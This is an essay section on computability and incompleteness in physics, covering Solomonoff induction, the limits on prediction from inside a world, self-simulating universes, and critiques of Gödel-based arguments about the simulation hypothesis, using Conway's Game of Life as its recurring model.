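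Gödel's theorem is a weak reason for accepting these drawbacks. For any single statement that is true or false, some halting program gives the right answer, as Geroch and Hartle point out for Fermat's last theorem, although Tegmark treats an independent statement as something that no halting program can evaluate. Even the relation about pairs of primes is computable. If there are infinitely many pairs, a program that always prints "true" is correct, and if there is a last pair, a program that compares *n* with it is correct. We may not know which program to use, but the relation is still well defined.

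Whether a Game of Life world satisfies Tegmark's hypothesis depends on which relations we count. A starting pattern can run every program in turn and send a glider through marked cell *n* if program *n* halts. "Cell *n* is live at generation *t*" is computable, so this world satisfies the hypothesis if we count only relations of that kind. But "cell *n* lights up at some time" is uncomputable. If we count it too, the hypothesis excludes this world and, by the same reasoning, the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. Otherwise, the hypothesis allows the world, but its undecidable questions remain. In both cases, every cell has a definite state at every generation, so the hypothesis is not needed to make this world well defined.

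Others draw the opposite conclusion from Gödel's theorem. Tegmark reports Barrow's suggestion that only structures complex enough for the theorem to apply can contain self-aware observers. A very large closed Life grid is a possible counterexample, because it could have room for McCarthy's physicists, yet every question about its history can be settled. Penrose argues that physics must involve mathematics to which the theorem applies, since people can prove things about undecidable statements. Tegmark replies that people in a computable universe can talk about uncomputable things without inconsistency.

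### Could evidence point to a non-computable world?

Inhabitants of the lamp world could run programs and compare the results with their records of the lamp. Whenever program *n* halted, they would find that the lamp had been on at time *n*. After thousands of matches and no exceptions, they might reasonably come to believe the law. Wei Dai has argued that a reasoner who followed a well-known ideal of rational prediction could not come to believe it.

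The ideal is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. In a simplified form, it predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s by combining every computable hypothesis about the sequence. Each hypothesis starts with some weight, usually more for shorter programs, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts each digit. Sterkenburg (2026) observes in *Solomonoff Induction* that treating these hypotheses as the only possibilities amounts to assuming something like the physical Church–Turing thesis. No program generates the lamp world's history, so that world's law is not among the hypotheses. It therefore has zero weight, which no amount of evidence can raise.

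Adding more hypotheses does not fully solve the problem. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai imagines a reasoner that considers every world describable in some more powerful logic. By Tarski's theorem, that logic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If aliens claimed to have a device that identifies which of those sentences are true, this reasoner would give their claim zero probability, but we would give it a small chance.

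Dai's second argument applies to any method *P* of assigning probabilities. The phrase "the first object to which *P* gives a probability below *n*", where *n* is an extremely small but easily described number, is a short description of an object. A method that favours things with short descriptions should therefore not make that object so improbable, but *P* does by definition. One can object that the phrase gives no program for finding the object. Dai answers that, for all we know, some uncomputable physical process might let someone find it and show it to us.

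Dai (2009) put this argument to a mailing list in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff induction does not need to assume a computable universe, only to predict about as well as any computable reasoner, and that we may be computable reasoners ourselves. A theorem supports this reply. Define the loss on each digit as −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to the digit that appeared. If a computable predictor has starting weight *w*, Solomonoff induction's total loss on any sequence, computable or not, exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/*w*), because Solomonoff induction gives every sequence at least *w* times the probability that the predictor gives it. For a weight of 1/1024, the difference is at most 10, however long the sequence.

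Dai then imagined an opponent with a hypercomputer who works out which digit the method gives the higher probability and always produces the other one. The method's best guess is wrong every time, while someone who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky replied that the method's probabilities would approach 50%, so its total loss would exceed a fair-coin predictor's by only a finite amount.

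*polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* gives a more concrete version of the problem. Aliens sell us a sheet with the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, and we slowly verify the first few. Solomonoff induction would soon give most of the weight to a simple computable hypothesis that the digits on the sheet are random and that our later checks will agree with them. This addresses the worry that it would still give the next digit on the sheet only a 50% chance of being correct, because the digits of omega look random to any program. It would therefore rely on the sheet, but it could not adopt the aliens' explanation of where the digits came from.

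Dai is therefore right that a reasoner restricted to computable worlds can never conclude that it lives in a describable but non-computable one. The restriction makes its predictions only slightly worse, at least compared with those of computable rivals. The success of computable theories is therefore weak evidence that the universe is computable, since they could predict almost as well as any computable reasoner even in a non-computable universe.

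Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. Sterkenburg gives a short proof based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most ½. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. A universe that satisfies the physical Church–Turing thesis therefore cannot contain a perfect Solomonoff reasoner.

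### The cost of the computation

The physical Church–Turing thesis sets no limit on time, memory or energy, so a process of 2^(10¹²²) steps still counts as a computation, even though it would be infeasible in practice. In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza estimated the resources needed to simulate our universe on a computer that obeys our own laws of physics. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a blog post by the writers of a published reply, summarizes three cases. The Planck length in the table is, in theory, the smallest meaningful distance.

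| What the computer simulates | Level of detail | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| the visible universe | the Planck length | more energy than the observable universe contains |
| the Earth | the Planck length | all the stars of a typical globular cluster, converted into energy, just to set up the starting state |
| the Earth | the scale that very energetic neutrinos can probe | geological ages of computing, even on a black hole, for each simulated second |

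The reply objects that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation hypothesis requires only that the people inside have convincing experiences. The computer could leave out most of the Earth's interior and fill in microscopic details when somebody looked. Vazza also grants that a universe with very different physical constants might have the necessary resources.

Vazza's estimates concern what a computer with limited resources could do, so they would not count against the thesis even if they were exactly right. David Wolpert's results address the further question of whether a universe can contain a computer that simulates it. Such a computer would also have to simulate itself.

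## What can be known of a world from inside it

A computer that simulates its own universe is part of what it simulates, so its output can change the events it predicts. Some of its forecasts must therefore fail, even in a deterministic world and however much computing power it has.

### A device that does the opposite

Suppose a Life pattern contains a predictor that must forecast at generation 1,000 whether a marked cell will be live at generation 2,000. It sends out a glider to forecast "live" and sends nothing to forecast "dark". A glider gun fires at the marked cell, and the predictor's glider would cross the gun's stream. A forecast of "live" is wrong because the predictor's glider destroys the one due at the marked cell, which stays dark. A forecast of "dark" is also wrong because the gun's glider gets through and the cell is live at generation 2,000.

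Conway's rule and the starting pattern determine both the predictor's forecast and what the cell then does, so someone running the same pattern on a separate computer could find out both in advance. If the predictor's program sends nothing by default, even the predictor can calculate that the cell will light up and store the result in a part of its memory not connected to the gun. But it cannot send this result as its forecast, because the glider would make it false.

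*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) presents the problem in general terms. A predictor announces *P*, its forecast of whether a device will output 0 or 1. The device learns of the forecast and always outputs the opposite, so a correct forecast would require *P* = not-*P*, which is impossible. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism implies *external* predictability, by an observer outside the universe, but not *embedded* predictability, by something inside it, because a forecast made inside the universe is itself a physical event with effects.

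A forecast can be correct even if announcing it affects the outcome. When a forecast has two possible values, a device can respond to it in four ways, and only one of them makes the forecast wrong whichever value is announced.

| How the device responds | After the forecast "live" | After the forecast "dark" | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| always lights the cell | live | live | "live" |
| never lights the cell | dark | dark | "dark" |
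| does what the forecast says | live | dark | either |
| does the opposite | dark | live | none |

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a version of this paradox reveals an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. Rummens and Cuypers disagree, because a simple circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 also falsifies any forecast of its output that it receives as input. They also reject the suggestion that a fast enough predictor could succeed by revising its forecast until the device had no time left to react. That would amount to waiting for the event, which a fixed deadline for the forecast rules out. A forecast hidden in a sealed envelope may well be right. In Scriven's version, however, the person has the same information and computing power as the predictor, and so can work out the secret forecast and defy it.

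Izolda Takács goes further and concludes that the paradox makes scientific determinism self-contradictory and rules out an omniscient predictor of any kind. That conclusion is right only if "scientific determinism" includes the claim that a predictor inside the world can announce everything. The Life pattern runs without contradiction, and the paradox does not affect a predictor outside the pattern.

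### Popper's arguments

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predictor cannot fully predict its own future. As Rummens and Cuypers summarize them, two of his three arguments are about information. A physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing, and it cannot contain enough information about itself.

Popper's remaining argument uses Gödel's theorem. In it, a computer will have to answer, at some later time, whether all the information it then holds is consistent. Popper suggested that the computer cannot predict whether it will be able to answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that we could build a better predictor that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict. A more general reply is that in a world like Life, a finite calculation determines whether a machine prints an answer by a given generation.

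According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), Popper also held that nobody can completely predict the growth of knowledge from within the world. Anyone who could fully state next year's discovery today would already have made it.

### Limits on forecasting, observing and remembering

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved a limit on forecasts, observations and memories that holds whatever the laws of physics are. The limit does not depend on anyone building a device that does the opposite of what is predicted.

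Consider all the complete histories of the universe that its laws allow. A device has a *setup*, which includes its program, its data and the question somebody asks it, and a *conclusion*, which is "yes" or "no". The device is part of the universe, so each history *u* determines both the setup *X*(*u*) and the conclusion *Y*(*u*). Let Γ(*u*) be some feature of the history, such as tomorrow's temperature in Paris. The device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup *x* such that

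in every history with *X*(*u*) = *x*, the conclusion *Y*(*u*) is "yes" exactly when Γ(*u*) = γ.

For each question of the form "Is the temperature 20 degrees?", there is a way to set up the device that guarantees the right answer. The definition does not mention time, so it covers memories as well as forecasts.

Every device fails to infer at least one feature, the opposite of its own conclusion *Y*. Let Γ be this feature, which is "yes" when *Y* is "no" and "no" when *Y* is "yes". To infer Γ, the device would need a setup in which it concludes "yes" exactly when it concludes "no", which is impossible.

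Wolpert shows how to turn this into a question about the future. Under the laws of physics, each state of the universe at noon today in which the device displays "yes" leads to a state at noon tomorrow, and H is the set of those later states. The device is asked whether the universe will be outside H at noon tomorrow. In classical mechanics, different states never lead to the same later state, so the universe will be outside H exactly when the device displays "no" today, and so either answer is wrong. The device cannot answer correctly even if it is infinitely fast, or if somebody has put the right answer into its program.

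This question is very artificial, because H is defined in terms of the device's own display. Wolpert proves that any feature of the world can be inferred by some device, at least in this abstract sense, so the theorem does not identify any fact that no device can infer. It also concerns only perfect reliability. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) describes these results as limits on what an agent can predict, observe, control or remember and "be guaranteed to be correct". They do not rule out a weather forecaster who is right 99 times out of 100.

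The limits on pairs of devices are less artificial. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a forecasting device, and any setting of one can occur together with any setting of the other. If each device could infer the other's conclusion, Ann could choose a setting that makes hers always agree with Ben's, and Ben could choose one that makes his always disagree with Ann's. The devices would then have to agree and disagree at once, so at most one of them can infer the other's conclusion. Three devices can each infer the next one's conclusion in a circle, but only if some combinations of their settings are impossible.

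Wolpert proves a similar result about emulation, where one device can reproduce the conclusion another would reach from any setup. No two devices can emulate each other, so a universe contains at most one device that can emulate all the others. He calls this, "somewhat tongue in cheek", a monotheism theorem.

### The whole present state

Breuer (1995), in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. An inhabitant of a world therefore cannot always tell exactly which state that world is in. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, and for deterministic and random ones.

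In the classical case, what an observer knows at a given moment depends on the observer's own state at that moment. If two states of the whole world differ only outside the observer, the observer is in the same state in both and cannot tell them apart. The theorem assumes that at least one such pair exists. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes this to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. In a finite world, such pairs exist because the whole world has more possible states than the observer, as with the 50-cell memory on a grid of 100 cells.

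For quantum systems, Breuer adds that observers cannot measure certain correlations between themselves and an outside system. These are the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen correlations, which quantum theory predicts for entangled particles.

Breuer's theorem does not prevent an observer from learning about any particular object, or about the rest of the world one piece at a time. It also limits only what the observer can know about the present. An observer whose memory can grow may later have room for a full description of the world as it was earlier, including the observer itself.

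### How a computer can simulate its own universe

Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, showed that some universes can contain a computer that produces such a description. He divides a universe into a computer and its environment. Time passes in steps, the environment has finitely many possible states, and the computer's memory can grow without limit. If the environment starts in state *w* and the computer in state *n*, the evolution function *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*) gives the state of both after *t* steps. Wolpert then defines two properties that a universe may have:

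- The *physical Church–Turing thesis* holds for a universe if its evolution function is computable.
- The *reverse physical Church–Turing thesis* holds for a universe if it can run every program. For any program and any input on which the program halts, there must be a starting state from which the computer's memory eventually contains the program's output.

The world with the lamp that reveals which programs halt lacks the first property. A closed Life grid lacks the second, because it has room for only limited computations. Life on an infinite grid with finite starting patterns has both, although the boundary between computer and environment is less clear. Wolpert does not assume that our universe has either property.

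A universe with the reverse property can simulate any universe with a computable evolution function, because it can run a program that calculates that function. It is less obvious that a universe can simulate itself. The simulation's result depends on the program the computer starts with, so that program needs a full description of itself. But a program that simply included a copy of its own text and further instructions would be longer than itself.

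Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that a program can use its own complete text in a calculation without receiving that text as input. For any computable function *Q*(*x*, *y*), there is a program *e* that outputs *Q*(*x*, *e*) when its input is *x*.

1. For any program *t*, let *s*(*t*) be the program that takes an input *x* and runs *t* on the pair (*t*, *x*). An algorithm can write out *s*(*t*) if it has the text of *t*.
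2. Let *k* be a program that takes a pair (*t*, *x*), writes out *s*(*t*), and then outputs *Q*(*x*, *s*(*t*)).
3. Let *e* be *s*(*k*). On input *x*, *e* runs *k* on the pair (*k*, *x*). The output is *Q*(*x*, *s*(*k*)), which is *Q*(*x*, *e*).

The text of *k* serves as both instructions and data, like the tape in von Neumann's self-copying machine. Wolpert describes von Neumann's proof as essentially identical to Kleene's earlier one.

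To simulate a universe up to step 1,000, let *Q*(*w*, *n*) be *g*(1000, *w*, *n*). The recursion theorem then gives a program *n*\* that reads the environment's starting state *w* and outputs *g*(1000, *w*, *n*\*). If the universe's own computer starts with *n*\*, this output is the state of the entire universe at step 1,000, including the computer. The program always halts, because *g* is computable for all starting states. (The proof uses a slightly stronger version of the reverse thesis, in which the program starts in the computer and the data start in the environment.)

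However, the output always arrives after step 1,000. If it were already in memory at that step, the memory would contain a description of both the environment and itself, which is impossible because that description is longer than the memory's contents. A contrary device therefore cannot falsify the output, because the output describes a step that has already passed.

A simplified version of one of Wolpert's examples shows how self-simulation can work. Suppose a universe consists of a computer and a lamp that switches between off and on at every step. The computer's memory starts with a note that the lamp is off, an instruction to describe step 5, and a counter at 0. The computer only counts until the counter reaches 5. It then copies what its memory contained at that step, calculates that five switches leave the lamp on, and records both. Its memory now contains a description of the whole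 universe at step 5.

Wolpert calls this kind of procedure a mild form of cheating, because the computer doesn't try to simulate the lamp until the chosen moment arrives. In another version, the computer works continuously, calculating the state of the universe at one moment, then its state when that calculation finished, and so on, always lagging behind.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

Rice's theorem rules out a general test for which universes can simulate themselves. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than properties of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program has it.

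To see why, suppose program *A* has the property and programs that never produce output lack it. For any program *p*, we can write a new program that first runs *p* and then does whatever *A* does. The new program has the property exactly when *p* halts, so a test for the property would solve the halting problem. If programs without output do have the property, the same argument works with a program that lacks it in place of *A*.

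Wolpert represents each universe by a program that computes its evolution function and, for these results, allows the environment to have infinitely many states. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a universe can simulate itself, whether it can run every program, or whether one universe can simulate another.

Wolpert also considers a universe that simulates itself accurately only up to some future time. At that time its inhabitants would split into two versions with identical pasts. He concludes that we can "never be sure" that this is not our situation. But Rice's theorem does not support this conclusion, because it applies to an infinite family of universes and leaves open what someone can prove about one of them. For example, Wolpert's own theorem about self-simulation shows that every universe meeting its conditions can simulate itself up to any chosen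 step, so an inhabitant who proved that their universe met those conditions would know that its laws impose no cutoff.

### Do observers make physics incomplete?

In *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories*, Uri Ben-Ya'acov starts from Hawking's remark that physicists and their models are part of the universe they describe. He argues that present theories avoid self-reference only because they leave out the observer. A universal theory would have to include observers and their choices of what to measure, so it would refer to itself. He says self-reference allows a theory to contain statements that negate themselves, as in the liar paradox. The theory would then be incomplete, which he takes to mean that it could not be deterministic.

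The weak step in *Observers, observations and referencing in physics theories* (Ben-Ya'acov, 2021) is the one from self-reference to incompleteness. Ben-Ya'acov grants that self-reference is often harmless. For example, two statements that each assert only that the other is true create no paradox. He also grants that physics so far has nothing like Gödel's formula, which is a statement of arithmetic and also a statement about what arithmetic can prove. He proposes to concentrate on self-reference instead, so that it no longer matters which kind of mathematics physics uses. But it does matter, because Gödel's theorem requires a consistent, effectively axiomatized system with enough arithmetic.

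Self-reference need not lead to failure. Wolpert's self-simulating program runs in a deterministic universe, uses a full description of itself, and halts with the right answer. Incompleteness does not imply indeterminism either, since the Game of Life is deterministic even though formal systems that describe it are incomplete.

The later paper adds an argument about levels of observation. Someone looking at the drawing of Rubin's vase sees either a cup or two faces. They can then notice themselves switching between the two, which is an observation of an observation. Ben-Ya'acov thinks this can continue without end, because nobody can observe a level from within it. He also thinks each level adds insights that the lower levels lack, so no finite set of principles could cover them all.

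This resembles the way a stronger formal system settles a weaker system's Gödel sentence but has one of its own that it cannot settle. Gödel proved that each system leaves something unsettled, whereas Ben-Ya'acov assumes that each level of observation needs a new principle. In Life, one pattern could record passing gliders, a second could record what the first had recorded, and so on for any number of levels, all governed by Conway's rule. Ben-Ya'acov also points out, as Jaki did, that nobody can rule out further surprising discoveries, but this point does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

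### The rules, the present state and the future

An inhabitant of a rule-governed world might want to know its rules, its complete present state or its whole future, which take very different amounts of information to describe. The rule of Conway's Game of Life fits into 18 binary digits, one for each combination of a cell's state (live or dead) and its number of live neighbours (0 to 8). The state of a closed ten-by-ten grid takes 100 digits. A list of the grid's future states up to the first repetition could in principle be far too long to store on the grid.

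| What the inhabitant wants | Which results limit it | What the limit rests on |
|---|---|---|
| the rules | none of the theorems in this section | – |
| the complete present state | Breuer's theorem | the observer is only part of the world, and in a finite world has fewer states |
| guaranteed forecasts of everything | the contrary device and Wolpert's theorem about devices | a diagonal argument |
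| a full forecast of the world, computer included, stored before the event | Wolpert's proof that self-simulation finishes late | the length of the description |

McCarthy's physicists inside the Game of Life could write down their fundamental physics in full, but they could never record the complete present state of their world.

A diagonal argument defeats a method by constructing a case that does the opposite of whatever the method answers. Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable and the proof of Rice's theorem work this way, and Gödel's proof is closely related. A device that reads a forecast about a cell and makes the opposite happen defeats a predictor in the same way, but it needs much less than Gödel's theorem does. It works even on a closed, finite grid in Conway's Game of Life, provided the grid has room for both the predictor and the device. ZFC can settle every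 question about the cell on such a grid, but the predictor still fails because its forecast changes the outcome.

The two kinds of limit also call for different remedies. On a finite grid, each cell added to an observer's memory can halve the number of states the observer can't tell apart, although some remain indistinguishable as long as any of the grid lies outside the observer. Extra memory doesn't help against the contrary device, but moving the predictor's glider out of the gun's path does, because the predictor can then announce what the marked cell will do without changing it.

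## Whether incompleteness shows that we are, or are not, in a simulation

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: civilizations usually die out before they can simulate people like us, advanced civilizations have no interest in doing so, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Bostrom's argument does not use Gödel's theorem. Others have tried to use the theorem to settle whether we are in a simulation, and have reached opposite conclusions.

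### From incompleteness to a larger world

An informal argument that circulated online starts from Gödel's theorem and concludes that we live in a simulation we can never leave. Its author admitted that it was no proof. It has six steps:

1. Ultimate laws of physics govern everything in the world.
2. We can write these laws as a consistent formal system.
3. By Gödel's theorem, some theorems of this system have no proof.
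4. Those theorems correspond to physical laws whose origin must stay a mystery to anyone inside the world.
5. A formal system for the laws of a larger world can prove that ours is consistent. Our world is a small part of the larger one and is in effect a simulation.
6. Since we cannot find out where our laws come from, we cannot find a way out.

The same reasoning applies to the larger world, so every level would be a simulation inside another.

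Step 3 is wrong as worded, because a theorem is by definition something the system proves. Gödel's theorem gives a *statement* that the system neither proves nor refutes, and it applies only if the system also contains enough arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms.

Even with that correction, step 4 depends on confusing an unproved consequence of the laws with an unexplained law. In a formal system for Life, Conway's rule is an axiom, so it has a one-line proof. The independent statements are ones like "this pattern never dies out". Inhabitants might well wonder why their world follows Conway's rule rather than another, but incompleteness doesn't create that mystery. They could wonder the same thing on a large closed grid, where ZFC can settle every question about the grid's history.

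Step 5 starts from the fact that a stronger system can prove a weaker one consistent, but the stronger system need not describe a larger world. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the whole numbers are the same in both. The simplest way to get a proof that a system F is consistent is to add "F is consistent" to its axioms, which lengthens the list of axioms without changing the world they describe. A larger world also doesn't need a stronger theory. A Life pattern can contain a computer that runs another Life pattern, and the same axioms for Conway's rule then describe both worlds. If those axioms are consistent and contain enough arithmetic, they cannot prove their own consistency at either level.

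Being able to describe a larger world also does not show that one exists. If every describable world did exist, some larger world would contain ours regardless of what Gödel proved.

As for step 6, whether inhabitants can affect the outside depends on the computer and has little to do with what they can explain. Suppose somebody runs Life on a machine that crashes when a pattern outgrows its memory. The inhabitants could crash it by building glider guns, without suspecting the machine existed.

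In this argument, "simulation" means any world that follows set rules, with the Game of Life as the model, so step 1 already assumes the conclusion. A simulation in Bostrom's sense needs somebody outside it to run it, and none of the six steps shows that such a person exists.

### Would a simulator know more than we do?

In 2026 Kristiansen, writing with an AI agent called Rick, argued from incompleteness that we are probably not in a simulation. On this view, a simulator's computer is a more powerful formal system than the simulated world, so it could in principle decide truths that the inhabitants cannot. If the universe is a computation with nothing outside it, the incompleteness is permanent. Kristiansen therefore treats undecidable problems in physics as evidence for a universe that computes itself, but is only about 55% confident that undecidability can distinguish the two cases.

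An ordinary computer outside a simulated world faces the same halting problem as a computer inside it. Take the Life pattern that searches ZFC for a contradiction. The simulator will see the marked cell light up if it ever does, but could watch a dark cell for a trillion generations without learning from the run that it will stay dark forever. A faster machine lets the simulator see distant generations before the inhabitants reach them, but there are always later ones. Both the simulator and the inhabitants could prove that the cell stays dark by adopting a stronger axiom, such as one stating that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

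A simulator with a hypercomputer could solve problems that no Turing machine can. But this would not change what the simulation's inhabitants observe about undecidability, because Turing's result is a mathematical theorem and holds inside a simulation or outside one. We should expect physicists who study idealized models to find undecidable problems whether or not we are in a simulation, so finding them is not evidence for either hypothesis.

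### The argument that no computer could simulate the universe

Faizal, Krauss, Shabir and Marino reached a much stronger conclusion. UBC Okanagan announced in a press release, *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* (2025), that they had "mathematically proven" that the universe cannot be a simulation. The four had published their paper in the Journal of Holography Applications in Physics, which received it on 6 June 2025 and accepted it eleven days later.

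The argument of Faizal and colleagues goes as follows.

1. General relativity breaks down at singularities, such as those at the centres of black holes. Spacetime is therefore not fundamental and must emerge from something deeper, which a theory of quantum gravity has to describe.
2. Such a theory is a formal system F. It has a first-order language with symbols for quantum states, fields, curvature and so on, a list of axioms, and the usual mechanical rules of inference.
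3. F must meet four criteria. It is effectively axiomatized, it can express arithmetic, it is consistent, and it is "empirically complete", which means that it covers all physical phenomena from the smallest scales to the whole cosmos.
4. By Gödel's theorems, F leaves some truths unproved and cannot prove its own consistency. By Tarski's theorem, F cannot define truth for its own statements. By a theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, F cannot settle sentences above a certain complexity.
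5. The unprovable truths include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a particular black hole.
6. A complete theory therefore needs an external truth predicate T, whose axioms no algorithm can list, and a non-algorithmic rule of inference. F together with these additions is the "Meta-Theory of Everything".
7. The meta-theory produces the universe. A simulation is an algorithm and can reproduce only the part that F covers, so the universe is not a simulation.

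They call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

The argument does not depend on who runs the algorithm, so if it worked, it would rule out any computable universe, including one that nobody had built. It does not depend much on quantum gravity either. In *The Universe is No Simulation*, a discussion that fresh_42 started on Physics Forums, one contributor remarked that the same structure would work for "the Theory of Packing a Lunchbox".

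The argument would also apply to the Game of Life, as a contributor called djbinder pointed out in Denkenberger's forum thread *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025).

| Stage of the argument | Quantum gravity | The Game of Life |
|---|---|---|
| the formal system | axioms from which spacetime emerges | axioms for Conway's rule and a starting pattern |
| the unprovable truths | supposedly, exact states of black holes | statements such as "this pattern never dies out" |
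| the addition that makes the theory complete | a truth predicate with unlistable axioms | a truth predicate with unlistable axioms |
| the conclusion | no computer can simulate the universe | no computer can run Life |

People have been running Life on computers since the 1970s, so the reasoning must go wrong somewhere in the right-hand column. The first three rows are acceptable. For a suitable pattern, there is a set of all the true statements about its history, and no algorithm can list that set. But the way the cells change doesn't depend on this set. "This pattern never dies out" is true because the pattern is alive at generation 0, at generation 1, and so on. Conway's rule produces each generation from the one before, so a program that applies the rule leaves out nothing in the pattern's history.

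On a more generous reading, which another contributor quoted in Denkenberger's thread, we could force the simulator to decide an independent statement by building a physical counterpart of it. The pattern that searches ZFC for a contradiction is such a counterpart, but the simulator still only has to compute the pattern's next generation.

### What the truth predicate is for

Faizal and colleagues get from incompleteness to a truth predicate by using "complete" in two senses. Their fourth criterion requires a theory to cover all physical phenomena, while Gödel's theorem shows that F is not deductively complete. A theory could correctly predict every experiment that ends after a finite time and still leave open whether some process ever stops, so deductive incompleteness is not the same as failing to cover all physical phenomena.

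*Discussion on Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, a 2026 letter in the same journal, endorses the conclusion about simulation but recommends dropping the demand for completeness. This is sensible, but it removes the reason for adding T, and with it the argument against simulation.

The definition of T also prevents it from certifying F's Gödel sentence G, which Faizal and colleagues want it to do. One condition on T is that it certifies a statement only if the statement holds in every structure that fits the axioms of F. Since F does not prove G, some structure fits those axioms but makes G false, just as a deviant version of Life can fit the axioms for the real one.

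The natural repair is to let T certify whatever is true in the one structure the theory is meant to describe. T is then much like true arithmetic, which is complete and consistent, though no algorithm can list it. The existence of such a set doesn't show that a universe can't be simulated, because the Game of Life has one too and a computer can run it.

*The Meta-Theory of Everything and The Retreat into Mysticism* (2026) accepts the limits on proof but objects that Faizal and colleagues do not explain how "non-algorithmic understanding", which T is supposed to represent, operates or how anyone gains access to it. The formalism does not explain this either, since T amounts to a list of right answers with no account of where they come from. The essay concedes more than it has to when it allows that the states of black holes may be undecidable in principle.

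### Chaitin's theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of binary digits *s*, written K(*s*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *s*. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because the shortest program that prints it contains more or less the whole record.

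Chaitin (1974) applied this idea to formal systems. The theorem that now bears Chaitin's name is that for every consistent, effectively axiomatized system F with enough arithmetic, there is a number *c* such that

F proves no statement of the form "K(*s*) > *c*", for any string *s*.

Yet nearly all such statements are true. Fewer than 2^(*c*+1) programs have at most *c* digits, so only finitely many strings have a complexity of *c* or less.

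To see why F cannot prove any of these statements, imagine a program that goes through the proofs of F until it finds a proof that some string has a complexity above 1,000,000, and then prints that string. The program has to contain the axioms of F, a proof checker and the number 1,000,000. Say that this takes 10,000 digits. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,000 digits would print a string that, according to F, no program of a million digits or fewer can print. F could also confirm the run, because it is a finite calculation, so F would contradict itself. If F is consistent, the search therefore never succeeds. (A system with very long axioms may need a number larger than a million.)

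Faizal and colleagues instead state that any *sentence* whose own complexity exceeds a certain constant is independent of F, which is false. Let *s* be the record of a million coin tosses, read as a number. The sentence "*s* = *s*" is about as complex as *s*, since anyone who has the sentence can copy *s* out of it, but it has a one-line proof. Calude, a computer scientist, gives a similar example, "*n* + 1 = 1 + *n*", which Peano arithmetic proves for every *n*, however complex. More generally, Calude notes that only finitely many sentences have a complexity below any given bound, while every theory has infinitely many theorems, so every theory proves sentences more complex than the bound.

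*Quantum gravity cannot be both consistent and complete*, a companion essay by Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), tries to prove the false version. It argues that a program of at most *n* digits cannot generate a string of complexity greater than *n*, and that such strings therefore cannot correspond to provable statements. But a short program can print all the theorems of a theory one after another, just as a short program can print all the whole numbers. The extra digits are needed only to pick out one particular theorem from the list.

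A similar claim is true for a different measure of complexity. Calude and Jürgensen (2004), in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, proved that a theory's theorems cannot be much more complex than the theory itself under this measure. It in effect subtracts a sentence's length from its Kolmogorov complexity, so "*s* = *s*" no longer counts as complex. Faizal and colleagues use ordinary Kolmogorov complexity.

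In *Application of Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem to Quantum Gravity*, Faizal, Shabir and Khan (2025) state the theorem correctly at one point but misapply it. They suppose that *c* is a million digits for the true theory of quantum gravity and that a detector records a gravitational wave whose description takes ten million digits. They take the difference of nine million digits to measure how much of the signal the theory fails to capture.

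A random starting pattern on ten million squares of a Life grid also has a complexity of about ten million digits. A formal system for Life whose *c* is only a million can still derive the next generation cell by cell if it is given the pattern. It cannot prove that the pattern has no description shorter than a million digits, but that fact is about programs that print the pattern and doesn't affect how the pattern evolves.

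### Black holes and undecidable models

The claim about black holes depends on the false version of Chaitin's theorem. By Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking's formula, a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon. Specifying one exact microstate of a black hole with the mass of the Sun would therefore take roughly 10⁷⁷ binary digits. Faizal and colleagues suggest that this makes statements about particular microstates too complex for the theory to prove.

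A theory might fail to yield a particular microstate for much simpler reasons. If a formal system for Life contains Conway's rule but no starting pattern, it lacks the data to prove whether a given cell is live at generation 10. Once we add a finite starting pattern to the axioms, a calculation settles the question, however complex the pattern is. Similarly, if the laws of quantum gravity are deterministic and computable, a black hole's microstate follows from a full description of the matter that formed it. If the laws are partly random, they give only the probability of each microstate. In both cases, the statement about the microstate is very different from a Gödel sentence, which concerns infinitely many numbers at once.

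Faizal and colleagues also cite undecidable problems in physics, such as the spectral gap and thermalization, as empirical support for their meta-theory. They count any experiment or exact model with a property that no algorithm can determine as a "concrete witness" that T operates in the universe. However, only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable, and an experiment can answer only finitely many of them. The evidence also consists of theorems about idealized models that nobody has built, so it is not empirical.

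Those theorems fit a computable universe very well, because most of the proofs build an ordinary computer into the model.

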